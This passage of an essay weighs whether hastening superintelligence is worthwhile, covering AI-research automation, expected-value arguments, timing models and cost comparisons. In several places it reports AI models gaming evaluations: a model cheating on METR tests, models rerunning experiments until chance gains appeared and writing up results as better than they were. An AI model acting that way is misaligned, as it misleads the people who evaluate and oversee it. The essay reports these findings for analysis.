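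Thorstad's own evidence is less one-sided than it looks. He cites a finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. That makes about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. Now suppose that AI did the research, and that each doubling of computing power also doubled the number of AI researchers. Their effort would grow much faster than the difficulty, and each doubling would take

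1.14 ÷ 2 = 57%

as long as the last. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress speeds up, provided that the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

The evidence from chess is also weaker than it seems. Every additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

It is harder to dismiss the risk that a single slow step, such as building a new chip factory, could hold back explosive growth. But hastening AI could matter a great deal even without that growth. The AIs in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would only need to be very numerous and somewhat better than the best people.

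### AI doing AI research

By 2026 researchers could test part of the argument directly. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Year | Model | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
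| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The length has risen 1,440-fold in about four years, doubling roughly every five months. Clark concludes that AI has already automated a major component of AI research, because it writes much of the code and increasingly tests it.

The latest models are hard to measure in this way. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure but more than 270 hours if it counted as success (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered neither figure reliable, but concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

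Writing code is only part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could also make a discovery. Epoch AI chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

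Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training scored higher but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

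In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an even less definite task. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often after testing them on poor data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they left more than half of one of their budgets unspent.

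The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and also that some of them were already known as sceptics. But their results agree with Epoch AI's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from its own work.

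Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August fits this picture. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In no area that Anthropic measured did Claude work entirely without people. If that 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

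1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work, but a research process that still relies on people for judgment can't yet produce the explosion in Bostrom's model.

None of this makes full automation remote. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that it has crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Even in a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. People can reasonably doubt these numbers, but they routinely plan for much less likely events, such as house fires.

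### Species or superintelligence

The second complaint, about resources, was a practical question for the mathematician John Baez. In 2010 he had decided to leave pure mathematics and was looking for more useful work. He believed the world was in an ecological crisis, and in an interview published in 2011 he asked Yudkowsky what he should do if AI came too late to help.

Yudkowsky had no firm date for AI, though he thought his own behaviour implied a median of around 2030. He didn't think the decision should depend on the date. He argued that people choose causes by how helping makes them feel, and that this feeling barely changes with scale. In one study, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

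He then compared two histories of the universe, one in which 95% of non-primate species survive this century and one in which 80% do. He thought the difference between them was small next to the difference between a universe full of flourishing civilisations and one in which intelligent life dies out. He also noted that millions of people already worked on environmental problems while hardly anyone worked on making AI safe, so an additional person could do much more for AI safety.

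The second part of this argument depends on how many people work on each problem, and Yudkowsky said he might have advised differently if the numbers had been reversed. He was also arguing for safety. Someone who wants to speed up today's large AI industry can't use the same argument.

A LessWrong post, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, argues that wars and global warming also affect humanity's chances of survival, so people can't neatly separate present problems from existential ones. Yudkowsky had already argued that working on an ordinary problem is an indirect, and so usually weaker, way to reduce existential risk. That seems right if someone has a good way to reduce the risk directly, but if nobody does, preventing a war might do more.

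Baez joined the discussion and wrote that the interview had helped persuade him not to do environmental work of the usual kind, though it didn't lead him to work on AI. He wanted a new project that would use his forty years of mathematics. Another commenter had been asking well-known people where to give money, and found that most accepted the arguments about AI and then ignored them. Baez, Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Greg Egan all suggested Médecins Sans Frontières, which provides emergency medical care.

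### Long odds and enormous prizes

Yudkowsky told Baez that even a large chance of saving more species could hardly compete with a tiny chance of saving intelligent life. This argument raises a familiar worry about expected-value reasoning, that a large enough benefit can justify almost any effort, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Take the 10¹⁶ future lives in the estimate by Bostrom that Thorstad criticised. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them saves, in expectation,

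10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives

Suppose a project has a one in a trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion lives. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, so by this measure it is better than a project that is certain to save 1,000 people, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. If the chance is instead one in a quadrillion, the expected value falls to ten lives and the certain project is much better. Nobody could tell from evidence which of the two probabilities was right. An advocate can also always answer by imagining a larger future. In *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, one commenter suspected that people find it easier to think of ever larger prizes than of ever smaller probabilities.

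Baez thought a person could reasonably choose a good chance of doing a little good, such as teaching mathematics, over a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. Another commenter objected that, by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone who chooses consistently acts as if maximising the expected value of something. Baez replied that the theorem assumes people can rank all their options. Someone changing careers makes the choice once and can't list all the options.

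His preference doesn't have to conflict with the theorem, because the thing that people maximise need not be the number of lives. Suppose that someone values saving lives in proportion to the square root of the number saved, so that saving 100 times as many people is ten times as good. Saving 1,000 people for certain is then worth about 32. The long shot compares with it as follows:

| Chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives | Expected number of lives | Value by the square root |
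|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 10 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 trillion | 1 million |

This person ignores the long shot when its chance of success is one in a trillion but takes it once the chance exceeds about one in three million. The square root is incompatible with the total view, which counts the last life saved as much as the first. Under both ways of counting, the larger prize is the better choice once its probability is high enough, so the worry about tiny probabilities matters less as the Singularity becomes more likely.

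The relevant probability is the chance that someone's work changes the result, which can be tiny even if the Singularity is nearly certain. Suppose 10,000 people together raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. On average, each person raises it by one in a million. That is a long shot for one person but not for the group, and the same is true of voters in a large election. A plan that would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working even if everyone joined is much harder to defend.

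A higher probability also makes it easier to learn from evidence. Researchers can judge a 30% forecast by how often similar forecasts come true, but nobody can do this for a forecast of one in a trillion. However, the evidence from 2026 is mostly about whether AI will soon do research by itself. It doesn't show that one more person can improve the result, or that hastening it would help.

### Attention, money and careers

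Professional researchers made the second complaint too. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which regretted a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook more immediate opportunities and problems. His examples of problems with better evidence behind them include unexplained decisions by machines and disruption of the labour market.

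In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Singularitarianism, effective altruism and several related movements under the acronym "TESCREAL" and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements made AGI a goal of the AI industry, and that the promise of utopia or the fear of extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for present harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They want engineers to build systems for specific purposes, which people can test properly, instead of machines meant to do everything.

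Their point about testing is strong, because nobody can test a machine on every task if it is meant to do all of them. The history of the movements is weaker evidence about priorities. A forecast can be true even if it comes from a movement with bad origins, and companies have a commercial reason to build AI that can do many kinds of work. Even if the Singularity inspired the founders of some companies, most of the money now spent on AI might have gone into it anyway.

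Present harms are real whatever people believe about the Singularity. In a June 2026 note on his *Interview with Micah Zarin*, Baez regretted not saying that today's AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that a few very rich people are profiting from it at everyone's expense. Faster AI development could make all three problems worse before it helped solve any of them.

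Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk crowds out concern for such harms. In three online experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about different risks. People who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

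This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It applies less to years of news coverage than to a few headlines, and hardly at all to money or careers. Someone who worries about two problems still can't give the same dollar or working hour to both. A foundation could move its whole budget from malaria to AI without making the public any less worried about malaria.

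There is some evidence that donors did redirect their giving. Thorstad writes that the Singularity hypothesis contributed, through effective altruism, to a large shift in donations away from global health and towards preventing existential catastrophes, but he gives no figures. To measure the loss, one would also need to know what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. If someone gives $100 to AI safety, malaria prevention loses $70 if they would otherwise have given that much to it, but nothing if they would have spent the whole $100 on a holiday.

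Many of the resources involved never belonged to charities. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Concern about existential risk has therefore not taken over even Anthropic's research. Anyone who thinks AI takes too much from present problems has more to object to in the other 94% than in the charities that worry about superintelligence.

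In a different version of this complaint, Aaronson suggested that before people upload their brains to computers, a reasonable first step might be to bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that hadn't yet had it. Mitchell Porter, commenting on *The Singularity Is Far*, replied that humanity can't put off one job until the other is finished, so people should divide the work. His reply answers anyone who wants nobody to work on superintelligence, but it also counts against the claim that everyone should, since teachers and doctors may do more good by staying in their jobs.

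### Waiting for it or working for it

Some of the sharpest critics of Singularity thinking were themselves enthusiasts for future technology. In his comment on Vinge, More observed that the idea combines excitement about technology with the hopes of Christians awaiting the end of the world. He found the idea appealing and thought this was a good reason to examine it critically. David Brin, a science-fiction writer, added that such hopes often come with contempt for present society and a belief in salvation outside it.

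Anders Sandberg worried most about the version in which people become something completely unknowable. He complained that many discussions stopped as soon as someone said that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He thought this made people feel helpless. Hanson reported that Vinge's admirers rebuked people who tried to look further ahead, and he asked Vinge to correct those admirers. Bostrom argued that if people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they can't know how to make it go well and have no reason to try.

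James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, made a more political criticism in a 2008 essay. Premillennialist Christians expect Christ to return suddenly to a worsening world, so they have little reason to reform it. Postmillennialists believe people must build a better world first, and many have campaigned for social reform. Hughes saw similar tendencies among people who expect technology to transform the world. He warned that waiting for a sudden rescue can lead to fatalism and to neglect of the political work that dangerous technologies require.

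Yudkowsky's contribution to Hanson's collection shows both tendencies. He wrote that the Singularity happens to every civilisation that doesn't destroy itself and would happen to ours, which could suggest waiting for it. He also wrote that "The Singularity is when we make it", and explained that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target, not a prediction. These statements are consistent if people can't prevent the Singularity forever but can change its date, or can die out first. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense therefore actively works towards the Singularity.

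But being active doesn't make someone critical. In the same piece, Yudkowsky wrote that if superintelligences exterminated people, it would be for reasons those people would accept if they were intelligent enough. Someone who believes this can explain away any warning sign, because they would take even the worst outcome to mean only that the machines knew better. His early advice to leave politics alone, following Clemmensen's Law, also fits Hughes's complaint.

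That complaint applies much less to the people who now expect superintelligence. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes how Amodei called in September 2026 for government regulation and a broader slowdown, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The three executives were hardly neglecting politics, but they all run companies that profit from AI, so the public has good reason to examine what they say about its promise and its pace.

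## Whether earlier arrival would reduce other dangers

Some people want superintelligence soon because they expect it to protect humanity from other dangers. Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Newer versions rely on a risk that people face every year instead of a single deadline. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid wars, counter new biological weapons and advise leaders on the likely results of major decisions. He also expects the danger of living without one to grow as other powerful technologies appear. If he is right, people deciding whether to wait have to weigh the benefits of more preparation against the risk from these other dangers in the meantime.

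### Background risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished background risk, which he called state risk, from transition risk, which he called step risk. Background risk builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. At 0.1% a year, it comes to almost 10% over a century. Transition risk is the danger involved in getting out of that situation, and people face it only once. Bostrom gave the example of a heart patient, for whom the disease is a background risk and the operation is a transition risk.

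According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, Bostrom thought the background risk before AI was low compared with the risk from the transition to AI. This was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware, which brings AI sooner, is probably bad.

The guide also gives an argument against this judgment. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If this step, known as the Great Filter, is ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate, because it would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. Other dangers, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, would then be worse than they look, which is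 a reason to hasten the singularity. But the hard step could be behind us, perhaps the origin of life. One commenter thought this more likely, because the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

### The best moment to launch

Binder turned the comparison into a rule in 2021. He assumes that people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like, that an aligned one ends all other existential risk, and that a misaligned one kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome. Let

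- h be the background risk per year,
- S be the chance that humanity survives until the launch,
- a be the chance that a superintelligence launched at that time is aligned.

The chance of a good outcome is S × a. During each year of waiting, S shrinks by the fraction h, while safety work makes a larger. Waiting helps as long as a grows by a larger fraction than S shrinks, so the best moment comes when

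(yearly increase in a) ÷ a = h

Suppose h is 0.1%. If a is 80% and rising by one percentage point a year, it is growing by 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%, so people should wait. If a is 99% and rising by only 0.1 percentage points a year, it is growing by about 0.1%, roughly equal to h, so it is time to launch.

To find the date, let p be the chance of misalignment, 1 − a, and suppose that it falls at a steady rate r. Then a rises by r × p a year, and the rule becomes

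r × p = h × (1 − p), so p = h ÷ (h + r)

Take a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. People should launch when the risk reaches 0.001 ÷ 0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes 29 years:

| Years before launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that the launch goes well | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
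| 10 | 99.0% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 97.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 99.9% | 95.0% |

In this example, hastening superintelligence helps only if it would otherwise arrive too late. Moving the launch from year 50 to year 29 raises the chance of a good outcome by 1.2 percentage points, but moving it from year 20 to year 10 lowers that chance by 3.5 points. Bostrom's 2026 models allow much earlier launches because they include the deaths of individuals, which are far more frequent than extinctions.

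The background risk in this example never falls, so humanity is certain to die out if it never launches a superintelligence. People should therefore launch one eventually, even if it stays very dangerous, because a small chance of survival is better than none. This conclusion depends on superintelligence being the only way to escape the background risk.

A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of destruction each year, for instance in a nuclear war, then by the same formula it would launch once the risk fell to 8.7%, after eight years instead of 29. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could then backfire, because the government would launch at once, when it might otherwise have waited long enough for other countries to negotiate a halt. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a related problem, in which the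 United States and China speed up their AI investment even though both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

### Estimates of the background risk

The answer depends on the size of those dangers, which nobody can measure directly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set today's risk of a human-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, a figure Nicholas Stern assumed in his review of the economics of climate change. For natural dangers, they cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on the history of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species last. Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes are therefore hardly any reason to hasten the singularity.

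In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total of one in six leaves about 7% for everything except AI, or 0.08% a year.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reported lower figures from a tournament held in 2022. Specialists gave a median estimate of 6% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 3% for extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 1% and 0.38%. The next table applies Binder's rule to these estimates, again with a launch risk that falls by 10% a year:

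| Estimate | Risk from AI | Other risk per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.08% | 25 years |
| Specialists | 3% | 0.04% | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.008% | 15 years |

The waits in the table are rough, because subtracting one median from another is not strictly valid. They are also probably too short, because the figures for AI allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and for any preparation people make first, and a launch today would be more dangerous. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but his wait is only ten years longer because his estimate of the background risk is higher too. The timing therefore depends mainly on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. Goff (2025) ranks dangers by the response they call for and puts misaligned AI above nuclear war and synthetic biology, which also favours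 waiting.

If the launch risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, launching now is justified only if the background risk is at least about 1.2% a year, some 15 times what Ord's figures imply. If safety work lowers the launch risk by only 1% a year, a background risk of 0.11% a year is enough, which is not far above Ord's. The case for hurrying to protect humanity is therefore much stronger if alignment research is nearly stuck than if it is going well.

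### Growing out of danger

Background risk might also fall without superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's model, discussed earlier, allows for this because people spend more on safety as they get richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), the first draft of that work, Aschenbrenner used the model to examine whether faster growth makes humanity safer.

Faster progress could reduce total risk by shortening the time humanity spends in danger, even though the yearly risk may rise sooner. Suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and that humanity has to pass through every level on the way up. The risk at each level is then the yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there. If one level carries a risk of 0.2% a year, getting through it in five years instead of ten lowers the total from about 2% to 1%.

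If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If it does fall, faster progress brings the safe period closer. Stopping progress is the worst choice because it makes the present risk permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end in catastrophe.

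A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the danger peaks high enough. In the simple model, a higher peak is instead a stronger reason to spend little time there. The argument does fail if people can lower the peak by preparing for it, or avoid it altogether.

Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation adds the effect of wealth. He lets the population grow by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years, as a stand-in for anything that speeds up the economy. The yearly risk rises at first, and even an observer hundreds of years later would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people become rich enough to move more workers and scientists into safety sooner, and humanity's chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%. This benefit depends on the added growth being permanent. If the population booms for 40 years and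 then stops growing for 40, the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points, because people face more danger during the boom and end up no richer.

In the 2024 version, the risk starts at 0.1% a year, peaks after about 25 years and then declines, leaving humanity with a 65% chance of long-run survival. Moving every technology forward by ten years avoids ten years of risk, but raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The gain would disappear if the jump also raised the chance that AI kills everyone by slightly more than one percentage point.

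These results require Jones's γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. Otherwise people never give up enough consumption for safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. Most economic evidence puts γ above 1, but in the 2019 model safety spending must also be effective enough to keep up with the danger. Aschenbrenner found little data on how effective safety spending is and thought it surprisingly possible that it falls short.

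The assumption that societies spend the ideal amount on safety is also doubtful. Each country would rather leave the expense to others, and a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. If so, growth may pay for the weapons as well as the protection. In Aschenbrenner's simulations, risk takes centuries to rise and fall, so his prediction is hard to test and of limited help to anyone who expects superintelligence within decades.

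The assumption that matters most for hastening AI is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Humanity begins with some chance of surviving forever, and the acceleration reduces that chance to zero. Hastening AI looks more like this example than like general economic growth, unless it speeds up alignment research just as much.

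Finally, the simple argument is about the danger of having a technology, and superintelligence is mainly a danger when people first create it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover such cases with a number ζ (zeta), which describes how the yearly risk depends on the pace of new technology. If people double the pace, the yearly risk is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the total changes by a factor of

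2^ζ ÷ 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk and speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2 because rushed work leads to more mistakes, doubling the pace doubles the total risk. Good policy can offset some of this increase when one precaution covers many experiments. For example, a programme that tests sewage for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

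Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth does increase transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Their result is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it gives much less support to speeding up the technology whose transition people fear most.

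### New dangers on the way

AI may also raise the background risk long before it can protect anyone. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted way in and the models did their own security research and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had not expected any public model to succeed in 2026.

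AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results still show how quickly AI well short of superintelligence can acquire a dangerous skill, but they don't establish that AI can break into any well-defended company. A cyberattack is also unlikely to kill everyone.

Such skills also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects these models to reach the same ability during 2027. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed leading closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models is an effective safeguard, but that further training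 may undo it.

If widely available AI raises the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year until superintelligence arrives, the best wait in the earlier example falls from 29 years to 14, and the chance of a good outcome falls from 96% to 89%. This is a fair reason to get through the riskier period sooner, but hastening AI also makes that period begin sooner. If its start and end both move forward by five years, people spend just as long at the higher risk and avoid only five years at the lower one, which removes half a percentage point of risk. To gain much more, they have to shorten the time between the first dangerous models and a safe superintelligence.

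The best time for a long pause would therefore be before dangerous models spread, when each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk instead of 0.5%. This weakens Bostrom's case for hurrying to AGI and pausing there, unless developers can prevent others from obtaining the AGI or similar models during the pause. For cyberattacks, the lower-risk time to pause may already have passed.

### Protection without a Singularity

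Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked what could save humanity once technology lets a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He considered six answers:

1. Give up advanced technology.
2. Change culture so that fewer people want to destroy.
3. Build technical and social safeguards.
4. Alter human brains or genes to remove destructive impulses.
5. Give AGIs that are more rational than people the main control over dangerous technologies.
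6. Build an AGI that guards against these technologies but doesn't try to improve itself.

He was highly sceptical of the first two, because most people will not give up technologies they enjoy, and because he thought violence and dishonesty are too deeply rooted in biology for education to remove. He found safeguards somewhat plausible, but thought they would require worldwide surveillance and could fail if even one dangerous technology escaped them. Altering brains might work, but many people would refuse. A small group, however, could build an AGI that affected everyone, even if most people disliked the idea. That makes AGI a practical form of protection, but it also lets a few people impose it on the rest.

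In his sixth answer, Goertzel imagined an AGI that would protect people without bringing about the Singularity. This "Singularity Steward" would be somewhat smarter than people, and would watch for threats and keep human life much as it is while selected people slowly studied the next step. He thought it would be much easier to build than a safe self-improving AI, because it would only have to stay the same. But it might have to scan people's brains for dangerous thoughts, and he admitted that it could feel compelled to act in a fascistic way. He tentatively preferred a self-improving AI, but wanted much more research on primitive AGIs before anyone chose between the two.

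Narrower tools could reduce some of these dangers with less risk than a singularity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that differential technological development, such as prioritizing vaccines, may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord ranks engineered pandemics as the largest specific danger after AI.

Binder's rule gives an idea of how much such tools would help. In the original example, halving the background risk to 0.05% a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 96.2% to 97.8% and lengthens the best wait from 29 years to 36. Doubling the rate at which safety work lowers the launch risk raises the chance by the same amount, because the chance depends only on the ratio of the background risk (h) to that rate (r), but it shortens the best wait to 18 years. So a project that makes pandemics less likely can help the Singularity go well by making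 it safer to wait, even if the project has nothing to do with AI.

Vaccines and sensors can't prevent a war, and nobody can design a defence against a danger they haven't thought of. Ord gave unforeseen dangers the same one-in-30 chance as engineered pandemics. Narrower tools are least able to replace a superintelligence against unforeseen dangers, which it might recognise and stop when nothing else could.

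## Whether extra effort does more here than elsewhere

Someone with a spare hour or thousand dollars could put it into vaccines, malaria nets, alignment research or faster AI. Even if the Singularity is worth more than all the other options, faster AI could be a poor choice if the extra time or money hardly changes when the Singularity comes.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Donors and career advisers often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* describes importance, or scale, as how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability is how solvable the problem is, and neglectedness is how little attention it gets. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit, because a problem that suits a biologist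 may not suit a programmer.

Tractability sounds vague, but 80,000 Hours found a way to measure it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines it as the share of a problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources spent on it. For an easy problem this might be 10% or more, and for a hard one 1%. Now let W be the value of solving the whole problem, s the share that a doubling would solve, and R the amount people already spend. The next dollar is then worth roughly

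W × s ÷ R

Suppose that an early superintelligence would be worth 1,000 times as much as an end to malaria, and that doubling the resources for either goal would achieve the same share of it. If people already spend 10,000 times as much on AI as on malaria, the next dollar would still do ten times as much good against malaria.

The answer can change quickly as spending on a problem grows. In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored the risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The score was for making AI safe, not for hastening it, and hardly anyone worked on safety then. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and mentioned a $10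 million gift from Elon Musk for research grants. If spending on a problem grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, a thousandfold advantage falls to tenfold.

### Two developers and an industry

In 2000, hardly anyone was trying to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity Institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He thought a group of that size could probably bring about the Singularity if it had unlimited time, and he wanted more money only because he thought time was short.

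Yudkowsky needed $100,000 to begin. At $100 billion a year, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in that much about every 32 seconds. Revenue doesn't include most of the investment. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a total of about $500 billion that year on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI.

Extra money does less in such an industry for two reasons. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so companies can't turn every new dollar into faster research. A donor who funds a company that investors are eager to back may also only replace one of them.

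### The part Singularitarians played

The early Singularitarians probably did hasten AI, by helping DeepMind find an investor rather than by writing code themselves. In his plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the movement needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and noted that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. The wealthy investor Peter Thiel helped pay for the Institute and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at that year's Summit and used the trip to approach Thiel. His fund became one of the company's first investors.

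Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they feared Google would control AGI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funded, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

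Altman may have been teasing someone who wanted to stop his company, but the links are real. It is harder to tell how much time they saved. Researchers at the University of Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition using chips designed for video games, and a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither group needed the Singularity Institute. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, other companies would probably have built similar systems, perhaps a year or a few years later, but nobody has measured the difference.

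So effort can change the date. But these people changed it when a few million dollars could start a leading laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI now take in $3 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. Yudkowsky was also warning about AI by then rather than trying to hurry it. If he did more than anyone to bring AGI closer, he did so largely by accident, which should worry anyone planning to work on safety who assumes the work can't affect the date.

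### The price of a day

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about one every half-second. Suppose that superintelligence would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Bringing it forward by one day would then save 170,000 lives, and a donor can ask what it would cost to save as many in some other way. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, has estimates for four programmes:

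| Programme | Cost per person reached | Cost per life saved | Cost of 170,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 a year | $3,500 | $595 million |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 | $4,000 | $680 million |
| Cash for parents who have infants vaccinated | $146 | $4,500 | $765 million |
| Malaria nets | $6 | $5,500 | $935 million |

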